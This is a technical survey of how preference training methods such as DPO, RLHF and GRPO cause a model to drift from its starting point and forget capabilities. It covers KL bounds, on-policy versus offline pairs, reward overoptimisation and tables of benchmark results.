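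The result probably overstates the danger for DPO. SimPO's loss, unlike DPO's, does not include the starting model's probabilities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, also found that SimPO performs unexpectedly badly on responses that the model did not write itself. No run used preference pairs with on-policy responses, which would have been the natural comparison.

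### When the samples are out of date

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) asked how fresh the samples have to be. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, mathematics, and two safety datasets.

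Ordinary SFT used training answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while *Self-SFT* used the initial model's own. The initial model wrote five answers per prompt, and only the correct ones were kept. By the lemma, these follow the distribution closest to the initial model's among those that are always correct. The table shows the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points, with the forward KL on the new task in brackets.

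| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 26.2 (61) | 28.9 (48) | 24.2 (1,255) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 (52) | 34.6 (39) | 25.3 (797) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | −0.6 (71) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, SFT | 6.2 (48) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (847) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 (25) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (35) |

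Training on data from the initial model (Self-SFT) was not enough to prevent forgetting. In three of the six comparisons, it caused more forgetting than training on the larger model's answers.

This doesn't contradict the lemma, which is about the full distribution of correct samples rather than five of them. To see the difference, suppose a model gives one correct answer 80% of the time and another 20%. Raising the first answer's log-probability moves the gap between their scores by 0.2 units, and raising the second's moves it by 0.8 units the other way. If the model draws the samples itself, the average change is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. So once all the samples are correct, on-policy training stops moving the model on average. With a fixed set of five long answers, however, the SFT loss keeps falling as the model concentrates on those five out of an enormous number of possible texts.

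In *Iterative-SFT*, the current model writes new answers at the start of every epoch (a pass through the prompts). Chen, Razin and colleagues tested this with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, training until accuracy on the new task matched that of ordinary SFT, and found little or no forgetting. Training on answers saved from an earlier GRPO run also kept forgetting low, though slightly higher than with GRPO itself.

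Neither the KL penalty nor GRPO's way of comparing rewards explains the protection. Removing the penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval. Models trained with plain REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO, but usually forgot a similarly small amount. The main exception was again Llama on IFEval, where the 8B model dropped by 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO.

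The same study also tested KL as a predictor of the drop on other tasks and found a correlation of only 0.52, partly because KL values from different tasks aren't comparable. Llama-3.2-1B moved 71 nats on Countdown under GRPO and lost nothing, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B moved 3 nats on MMLU under Self-SFT and lost 14 points. Even within one task, the run with the larger KL did not always forget more. A developer can cautiously use KL to compare datasets built from the same prompts, but can't set one safe limit for all datasets.

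One of their tests, which is close to the concerns of preference training, measured win rates on AlpacaEval after training on each task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 41.6%. It scored 23.5% after SFT on IFEval, 11.6% after MMLU and 0.0% after Countdown, compared with 43.1%, 41.2% and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. On-policy training on checkable tasks therefore preserved conversational ability too, but it remains uncertain whether on-policy preference training preserves the rest of the model equally well.

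### When the new task is unlike the old ones

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget. In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that forgetting starts when the new target lies far from anything the model already does. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found the same in practice. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle images and text, on five recent and varied tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table compares average accuracy across the five tasks, measured just after training on each one and again at the end.

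| Model and training | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| 4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| 2B, SFT | 57.5% | 35.3% |
| 2B, GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% |
| 2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% |

The 4B model forgot a good deal after reinforcement learning with GRPO, though less than after SFT. Its average on general benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT. The KL penalty raised the larger model's final accuracy but lowered the smaller model's.

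Luo and colleagues explain this with a mismatch. The penalty measures KL on prompts from the current task, but forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

(range of the reward) × √(KL/2)

where KL is the forward KL per response on the *old* task's prompts, measured from the policy as it was after learning that task. With a KL of 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. At 2 nats the bound allows a fall of 100 points and so guarantees nothing. KL on the current task can stand in for this quantity only if the two tasks' distributions are close enough.

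They present this as a correction to Shenfeld and colleagues, who they say believe that the KL penalty helps prevent forgetting. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without a penalty and claimed that KL on the new task predicts forgetting. Switching a penalty on and off doesn't test that claim directly. The real disagreement is about when KL predicts forgetting. It did so for a single new task and a set of familiar benchmarks, but there is no strong reason to expect the same across a series of unfamiliar tasks.

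For preference data, then, on-policy responses to chat prompts mainly limit drift on chat prompts. They give much less assurance that drift is limited on coding or medical questions, so a developer needs to test those separately and perhaps include other data.

### Online and offline preference training

Studies of preference training have mostly compared quality, not forgetting. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that methods that sample from the current policy, or that lower the probability of some responses, generally outperform those that do neither. They call both kinds *mode-seeking*, meaning that the methods quickly concentrate probability on some of the good responses instead of spreading it over all of them. In the chemistry experiment, lowering the probability of some responses did not protect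 against forgetting. The two findings are compatible, because a loss can speed up preference learning without keeping the model closer to the reference.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, also found a clear advantage for online methods, which sample from the policy throughout training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses is preferred but worse at writing good responses, which is another reason not to judge a DPO run by its accuracy on held-out pairs.

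Coverage is nevertheless central to Song and colleagues' theory. A reference model has *global coverage* if, for some constant C, no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, and that the policy's possible shortfall grows in proportion to C. RLHF needs the condition only for policies within a certain KL distance of the reference, because its penalty keeps its policy within that distance.

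Global coverage is very demanding because it must hold for every possible policy, including one that always produces the least likely response under the reference model. C must therefore be at least one divided by that response's probability. For responses of a few hundred tokens, this makes C so large that the guarantee for DPO has no practical use. Offline DPO can move the model without limit from the reference where the pairs give no information.

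The theory already assumes that the reference model wrote the pairs, so using its responses does not remove the problem. Samples from the current policy do help, because they show which responses have gained probability. The reverse-KL penalty that Song and colleagues added to DPO uses such samples, so a developer with a fixed set of outside pairs can get some of the benefit of on-policy sampling without a judge.

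Movement outside the data can also help. Song and colleagues construct an example in which the pairs don't include the best response. Because the policy represents responses by shared features, DPO can still raise the probability of the best response while lowering the probability of both responses in the pairs.

### How on-policy pairs differ, and where they fail

Shao and colleagues compared UltraFeedback's original responses with responses the model in training wrote to the same prompts. For each pair, they computed the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. With the model's own responses, the differences varied less and averaged closer to zero. Two of the reference model's own responses are about equally typical of its output, whereas two outside responses often differ in how closely they resemble it. If the chosen responses come mostly from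 one source and the rejected ones from another, the labels also favor the first source's style.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, varied only which model wrote the responses. It trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO, once on pairs the model had generated itself and once on pairs from a smaller model, aya-3B. The self-generated pairs improved results in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's pairs, gains never exceeded 1.7 points, and many scores were flat or slightly lower. However, the outside pairs did not cause catastrophic forgetting, and they worked better than SFT on outside data. These effects are milder than the SimPO result, and suggest that offline DPO may fail to improve a model more often than it destroys old skills.

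On-policy pairs are not always safe either. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, training made the models refuse less even though they had written both responses in every pair. In the translation experiments on near-ties, the clear pairs also came from the model's own samples, but training on the Chinese–English ones at β = 0.1 made the model repeat itself. Both experiments sampled the responses before training and kept them fixed. A high learning rate, a low β or very similar responses can therefore cancel the advantage of on-policy text.

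How far the model moves depends on the training target as well as on who writes the responses. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses self-distillation, in which the model writes the responses but a teacher with extra context sets the target probability of each token. The paper proves that this target lies further from the starting model than it needs to for the same success rate. Although the corrections apply to text the model wrote, the teacher still determines their direction. A judge with strong, consistent tastes could have a similar effect in training on preference pairs.

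### Outside chosen responses with on-policy rejected ones

A popular compromise is to take the chosen response from a person or a stronger model and sample the rejected one from the model being trained. This method needs no judge if the outside response is reliably better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that if developers keep the chosen responses fixed and sample new rejected ones from the current model at every step, DPO is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

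The reason is the property that stops on-policy training once every sample is correct. While the margins are small, all pairs have nearly the same gradient weight. Lowering samples from the policy's own distribution has no effect on average, so only the push towards the chosen responses remains. The next term in the approximation is a weak pull towards the reference. Together they amount to minimising

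SFT loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ ref)

At β = 0.1, the KL term has a weight of only 0.05.

The reweighting formula for DPO gives the end point of this process. Replacing the distribution of rejected responses with the policy itself, and solving for the policy, gives

π(y) ∝ p₊(y)^(1/(1+β)) · ref(y)^(β/(1+β))

This is a weighted geometric average of the chosen distribution p₊ and the reference. At β = 0.1, the chosen distribution has 91% of the weight. In the earlier example, where the reference uses style A half the time and the chosen responses use it 60% of the time, the policy now settles at 59% instead of 98%. Refreshing the rejected side prevents the overshoot, but the policy still adopts the outside author's way of writing.

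An experiment with an 8B model that had SFT but no preference training supports the theorem. The table compares this form of online DPO with further SFT on the same chosen responses from UltraFeedback.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Further SFT | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
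| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 |

The two methods gave similar results on another dataset, Open Assistant 2, where both lost 1.5 to 3 points on MMLU and IFEval. The study didn't measure KL, so the similar scores don't prove that the two policies are equally far from the reference.

The same study also mixed small amounts of on-policy data into outside pairs. With high-quality chosen responses, replacing none, 10% or 20% of the data gave AlpacaEval scores of 34.5, 39.4 and 39.2, and GSM8K scores of 80.8, 82.2 and 81.9. MMLU hardly changed, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7 and 56.4. With poorer chosen responses, AlpacaEval rose by only about 2 points. Replacing 10% was enough to improve chat scores, and replacing 20% brought no further gain. The study went no higher than 20%, citing earlier reports that too much on-policy data makes training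 unstable. It also didn't measure drift, so its results don't establish how large the share must be to keep a model near its reference.

### Comparing the options

No study has measured KL for all the main options on the same prompts, so the expectations in the table come from the theory and the experiments above.

| Chosen | Rejected | Extra cost | Expected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author | Outside author | None if the pairs already exist | Hard to predict, and without a limit outside the data |
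| Outside author | Current model | One sample per prompt, and often no judge | Towards the outside author's distribution |
| Reference model | Reference model | Two or more samples per prompt and a judge, once | Small at first, but larger with many passes or a low β |
| Current model | Current model | Sampling and judging again in every round | Probably the smallest for a given improvement |

With 60,000 prompts, two samples each and three rounds, the last option requires 360,000 responses and 180,000 judgements. That is much less work than sampling at every training step, and the results with Iterative-SFT suggest it may give most of the benefit.

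If a developer has to use outside text, it is probably better if the same author wrote both responses in each pair. The author's general style is then equally common among the chosen and rejected responses, so by the reweighting formula it has no effect on the policy. Style does affect the policy when the chosen response is outside text and the rejected one is on-policy, because the outside style is always the chosen one. Yamamoto and Kawahara's factual-correction pairs had this form, and plain DPO on them mostly taught style.

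Another option is to have the model restate the training answers in its own words and then learn from the restated versions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes this method for SFT, where it reduced the loss of both general skills and safety behaviour. Applied to the chosen responses in preference pairs, it could keep an outside author's content while removing most of the style, though someone would have to check that the rewriting preserved the content.

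Responses very unlike the model's own may also fail to teach it anything. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), which trains smaller models on a larger model's reasoning, warns that DPO can stall if the smaller model assigns very low probability to the chosen responses. It proposes a round of SFT on easy questions first, to make such responses more likely. That may help the preference training, but the SFT itself moves the model towards the outside author and so further from its starting point.

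Developers who refresh their pairs each round also have to decide whether to update the reference model. If they replace it with the latest policy every time, β penalizes only movement away from the previous round's policy. Suppose each round's pairs show the same 60% preference for one type of response. At β = 0.1, the target shift is 4 nats per round, or 12 nats after three rounds. If they keep the original reference, the total stays at 4 nats.

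*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), one of the few studies to track forgetting on preference pairs themselves, applies DPO in several stages. Each stage uses the previous stage's model as its training reference, but the study computes all margins against the original model. Developers who train in rounds should likewise measure KL against the model they want to preserve.

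## Choosing pairs when a reward model stands between the data and the policy

In RLHF, the pairs train only the reward model. The policy trains on responses it samples itself, so the KL penalty also covers responses that appear in no pair, which the DPO loss can leave unconstrained. The pairs therefore have less influence on how far the policy moves than they do under DPO. They mainly determine the direction in which it moves and how much it really improves per nat of KL.

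### From a reward gap to a shift in the policy

In the optimal RLHF policy, the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities shifts from its starting value by the gap between their rewards divided by β. If the reward model scores one response 2 points above another and β = 0.1, the shift is 20 nats. If a reward model trained on different pairs scored it only 0.5 points higher, the shift would be 5 nats. Both reward models rank the responses in the same order, so their ranking accuracy on this pair is the same.

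Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 would have had the same effect as shrinking the gap, so a dataset that shrinks every gap by the same factor does nothing that developers couldn't do by changing β. Developers also commonly rescale rewards to a standard spread, which would restore the gap of 2 and the shift of 20 nats. The choice of pairs matters most when it shrinks some gaps more than others, because rescaling doesn't undo an uneven change.

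In theory, RLHF has an advantage over DPO. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) shows that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF maximises a form of win rate minus a KL penalty. Any improvement in the objective then means a higher win rate or a smaller divergence, whereas a lower DPO loss guarantees neither. In the paper's experiments, however, methods that optimise win rate did worse than the theory suggests because they are hard to train. The advantage also assumes that the reward model accurately scores the responses the policy ends up producing.

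### How much true reward a nat buys

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully what happens when the reward model is wrong. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and scored the policy's responses with the large one. As KL grew, the large model's score, which they call the "gold" reward, first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. They call this effect *overoptimisation*.

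They fitted one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one that the small model scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence,

gold reward (reinforcement learning) = d · (a − b · log d)

gold reward (best-of-n) = d · (a − b · d)

Here a and b depend on the reward model. The table uses the first formula with made-up values, a = 1 and b = 0.4.

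| KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.68 |
| 20 (the peak) | 1.79 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0 |

Stopping at 4 nats instead of 20 keeps 81% of the gain with a fifth of the drift. This is a good tradeoff for anyone who wants to preserve the starting model, and it doesn't require knowing where the peak is. The peak's location depends heavily on the quality of the reward model, and lowering b by a fifth moves it from 20 nats to 70.

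Training the reward model on more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. The KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, so it worked like early stopping, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit chosen for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

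DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC at seven values of β. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL grew, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. At low β, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and KL then kept growing while the summaries got worse. IPO was affected least. The paper also gives an example in which a perfectly balanced near-tie fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of its two responses, so the DPO loss stays at its minimum even if a third response takes all the probability.

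Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for how the achievable reward grows with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain grows in proportion to

√ min(log M, K)

The argument treats the rewards of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected highest reward among them grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K passes roughly log M, the data don't support further drift. For 60,000 pairs, log M is 11 nats, and ten times as many pairs would add only 2.3. If just 1% of the responses in the dataset are relevant to a given prompt, the 60,000 pairs support about 6.4 nats.

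To test the formula, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on them, and used best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 57% for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The trend held when they sampled noisy labels, a third of which disagreed with the gold ranking. But they trained no policies, and best-of-8,192 reaches only 8 nats, so 11 nats shouldn't be taken as a limit for reinforcement learning. The theory also treats all pairs as interchangeable, so it can't be used to choose which ones to collect.

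### Near-ties shrink the learned gaps

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive what happens if judges who see no difference between two responses have to pick one anyway and choose at random. They assume that the judges follow the Rao–Kupper model of ties. An ordinary reward model then counts half of the ties as wins and half as losses, and learns

gap = log[(P(win) + ½P(tie)) / (P(loss) + ½P(tie))]

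This is always closer to zero than the true gap. The next table applies the formula to a true gap of 2, with β = 0.1.

| How often equally good responses tie | Learned gap | Shift sought |
|---|---|---|
| never | 2.00 | 20.0 nats |
| 33% | 1.83 | 18.3 nats |
| 67% | 1.30 | 13.0 nats |
| 82% | 0.88 | 8.8 nats |
| 91% | 0.50 | 5.0 nats |

Shrinking the gap from 2 to 0.5 in this way requires judges who can hardly tell responses apart. Smaller reductions are more realistic.

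There is little evidence on reward models. In a simulation with a known reward function, Liu and colleagues found that a reward model with a tie option estimated the gaps more accurately than one without, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. Their tests on language models used DPO. *TODO* (2024) reports that margins under DPO grow more slowly as the share of ties rises. The claim that near-ties reduce the KL of an RLHF policy is an inference from these results and the formula for the optimal policy.

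The number of near-ties in a dataset depends heavily on how developers count them. Liu and colleagues used two large language models to find ties in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has over 160,000 pairs. One found 847 (about 0.5%) and the other 3,553 (about 2%). When ten reward models scored the same dataset, the average gap in score between the two responses was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 84% of the pairs. A developer who discards pairs with small gaps would therefore remove far more data than one who discards only the pairs a language model labels as ties.

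Near-ties may help more by correcting the direction of training than by shrinking the gaps. Without them, the translation model that Chen and colleagues trained with DPO learned strong preferences between equally good translations. If a separate reward model learns the same false preferences, the policy's KL from its starting point will grow as it is trained toward differences in quality that don't exist. None of these studies tested whether this happens. An alternative to random labels is to record the strength of each preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) extracts this from signals that rank one annotator's preferences by strength.

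### Easy pairs can teach surface cues

A reward model can label an easy pair correctly without learning what makes a response better. If the better response is also longer, better formatted and from a stronger model, any of these features could predict the label. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorted pairs into 20 groups by their average reward gap across ten reward models, and suggests that the pairs with the largest gaps may contain simple patterns that lead to fragile features. At β = 0.1, a reward model that adds half a point for length alone would shift the policy 5 nats towards the longer of two equally good responses.

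*Nemotron-Cascade* (NVIDIA, 2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs and took steps to avoid pairs that were too easy. For some pairs, a weaker model wrote the good response and a stronger model wrote the bad one. The stronger model received a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, so its response was fluent but answered the wrong question. A reward model can't judge these pairs correctly just by recognising the better writer.

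The best measurements of reliance on length come from DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested how well the length of a response predicts its log-ratio between policy and reference. Length predicted it better in smaller models and in runs with a smaller KL budget. A tight budget may therefore lead a model to learn mainly the crudest features of the pairs, such as length. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL but did not stop overoptimisation. Easy pairs could plausibly have the same effect through a separate reward model, but the studies here don't isolate it.

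### Rewards become unreliable as the policy moves

A reward model trained on the reference model's responses can be wrong about the policy's later responses, even with unlimited data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this happens because no reward model can represent human preferences perfectly. Training makes the reward model's errors small on responses like those in the training pairs, but its errors on other responses may be large. Once the policy starts producing different responses, a different set of reward model parameters would fit human preferences better.

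They correct for this without new labels by giving each existing pair the weight

[π(c) · π(r)] / [ref(c) · ref(r)]

when they retrain the reward model. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. If the policy has made both responses e² times as likely, the pair's weight is e⁴, or about 55. Such weights quickly become extreme, so the method can flatten them by raising them to a power below one. It retrains the reward model only a few times per run. On summarisation and chat, the final policies were better than those from ordinary RLHF or DPO. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapted a reward model to the policy's current responses, and the policy improved faster.

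The correction should yield more reward per nat of drift, but it also makes further drift worthwhile, so a developer who wants to preserve the original model's behavior still has to decide when to stop.

### An accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the pairs. They used a high-quality reward model to label all the pairs in place of humans. They then trained five smaller reward models on different mixes of responses from the starting policy (Pythia-2.8B) and from UltraFeedback.

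| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

*Reward variance* is the variance of the reward over responses the policy samples for the same prompt. It is low when the reward model gives all likely responses nearly the same score. Replacing on-policy pairs with outside ones halved reward variance. It also made the reward model less accurate at ranking the policy's own responses, which are the ones it would have to judge, and more accurate on outside responses. The 75% mix lost almost no accuracy on the policy's own responses and gained ten points on outside ones.

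A policy learns slowly when the rewards for its responses have low variance, because the gradient for each response depends on how its reward compares with the average. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If every gap between rewards shrinks from 2 to 0.5, the variance falls by a factor of 16, and this lower bound on training time rises by a factor of about 2.5. They put all rewards on a common scale before comparing reward models, so the differences in the table reflect how well each model separates the policy's responses, not the units of its rewards.

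They also built a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but has a variance of only 0.111. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models with about 60% to 66% accuracy on the same responses. For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect models beat training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL.

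A developer who wants to keep a model close to its starting point should value a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses more than the variance in its rewards. Inaccuracy causes drift, while low variance slows training and so uses more compute.

The experiment didn't vary the share of near-ties, so their effect on reward variance is an inference. The formula for learned gaps implies that random labels on near-ties should reduce the variance. Consistent labels may increase it. Two responses from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model are probably closer in quality than two UltraFeedback responses from different models, yet training on them raised the variance. Their labels came from a fixed scoring rule, so the reward model learned a real distinction even from narrow wins. It might have learned very little from the same pairs with noisy human labels.

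### One selection rule tested on both methods

Qi and colleagues tested their rule of keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap on both DPO and reward models. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-2B and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known answers. The table shows differences in RewardBench accuracy for the reward model and in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for DPO, both in percentage points.

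| Dataset | Reward model, against a random tenth | Reward model, against all pairs | DPO, against a random tenth | DPO, against all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | +1.7 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Skywork | +4.0 | −2.2 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.1 | −0.6 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| RLHFlow | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth in both uses, but reward models trained on it did worse than those trained on the full data on three of the four datasets. Most of the loss on Skywork was in reasoning, where accuracy was 83.5% with all pairs, 61.4% with the selected tenth and 63.4% with a random tenth. The random tenth did almost as badly, so the main cause was probably too little data. But on difficult chat questions, the selected tenth scored 77.9% and the full dataset 68.9%.

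A selection rule that works for DPO can therefore remove pairs that are needed to train a reward model. Qi and colleagues did not train policies against their reward models, so their comparison does not measure drift. RewardBench also uses fixed responses, and Razin, Wang and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on outside responses but not on the policy's own worked poorly for training the policy. To choose between two sets of pairs for RLHF, a developer would have to train a policy against each resulting reward model and compare the true reward at the same KL.

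## Checking that capabilities survive, and adding data to protect them

Comparing policies at the same KL shows which preference pairs give more improvement for a given amount of drift. It doesn't show whether the model can still do arithmetic or answer in a strict output format. Only a very small KL guarantees that such abilities survive, so developers have to test the ones they care about. They can also add data to protect abilities that the preference pairs leave at risk.

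### What a KL figure guarantees

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on forgetting, which is √(KL/2) for a benchmark that scores every response between 0 and 1. Here KL is the divergence per response on the benchmark's own prompts.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) derives the inequality behind it. Let P and Q be the two models' distributions, and let A be the set of responses at least as likely under P as under Q. Among scores between 0 and 1, the one whose average changes most between the models gives 1 to every response in A and 0 to all others. Its average changes by P(A) − Q(A). Merging the responses into two outcomes, those in A and those outside it, cannot increase the KL divergence, and for two outcomes the divergence is at least 2(P(A) − Q(A))². Rearranging gives the bound. Swapping P and Q doesn't alter the size of the largest change, so the bound holds for both forward and reverse KL.

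| KL per response (nats) | Largest possible change in average score | Equivalent KL per token in a 200-token response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 point | 0.000001 |
| 0.005 | 5 points | 0.000025 |
| 0.02 | 10 points | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 50 points | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 100 points | 0.01 |

Preference training usually moves a model well beyond 2 nats of KL, as in the DPO runs by Song and colleagues. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a looser bound in *TMS*, √(2·KL), which allows any change in score once KL reaches 0.5 nats. Their proof includes an extra factor of two that is needed only when scores range from −1 to 1.

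The bound also applies only to responses sampled from the model's full distribution. Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. If a model gives the right one-token answer 51% of the time and a wrong one 49% of the time, swapping these two probabilities produces a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. The accuracy of sampled answers falls by 2 percentage points, but the greedy answer changes from right to wrong.

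Even when the KL is too large to guarantee that capabilities survive, it might still predict forgetting. Khan and colleagues compared several kinds of SFT with reinforcement learning and found that methods that moved the model further from its starting point led to more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset, but on another, the correlation between KL and losses in instruction following was often negative. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance.

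Loss on held-out examples of the training task is also a poor warning of lost capabilities. When Khan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with SFT, this loss was lowest at step 1,000. By then, accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge had already dropped from 66.9% to 52.3%, about two thirds of its eventual fall.

### One set of pairs, three different outcomes

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tested how preference training affects tasks that need an exact output format. Yuan took Qwen3.5-4B, already fine-tuned on questions about company filings, and trained it with DPO on 549 of 647 preference pairs, repeating the run with eight random seeds. The loss averaged log-probabilities over tokens so that long responses did not dominate, and included an SFT term to keep the chosen responses likely.

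Most of the pairs (378) taught the model a style. The chosen response was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shorter version without the numbers, dates and section references. The other 171 pairs taught the model to call the right software tool, and their chosen and rejected responses differed only in the tool's name.

Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 questions each. In *extraction*, the model copies a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date into a JSON record. In *json*, it writes a tool call. In *router*, it replies with one of five fixed labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

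| Task | Format in the pairs? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (90% interval) | Log-probability of the correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 (−1.8 to +0.9) | −0.15 |
| json | Yes | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 (−5.3 to −2.0) | −1.04 |
| Router | No | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 (−34.9 to −25.5) | −1.47 |

The usual training measures did not show this. The implicit reward margin rose to about 7 and was nearly as large on held-out pairs as on the training pairs. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely, while the chosen ones stayed close to their starting probability. This run therefore avoided likelihood displacement on the training pairs, but the correct answers to the test questions still lost probability.

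KL also looked reassuring, levelling off at about 0.08 nats per token, but Yuan measured it only on the correct answers for extraction, the task that survived. Even for extraction, this figure guarantees little, because a 25-token answer at 0.08 nats per token reaches 2 nats. Measuring KL on the router prompts might have revealed the damage.

The router errors also changed during training. When the margin reached 3, about 20% of the outputs were not valid labels. Many were made-up labels written in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end of training, the share of invalid labels had dropped to 11%, but the share of valid but wrong labels had risen to 26%. A developer who only checked whether the outputs were valid would have concluded that the model was recovering.

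Strict scoring can make a capability look lost when only the output format has changed. At the same point in training, extraction accuracy was 62% under exact matching, because the model had started writing "1" instead of "Item 1", and 99% when both forms were accepted. The right score depends on the use, since software that requires "Item 1" may fail on "1".

It is unclear why performance fell most on the router task. Yuan suggests that its output, a bare label, is the format least like the long analyses in the style pairs. But performance on the extraction task may have held up because at least half its questions concern filings from the same companies and sections as the pairs. Extraction had no coverage and json had some, so coverage alone doesn't explain the results. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

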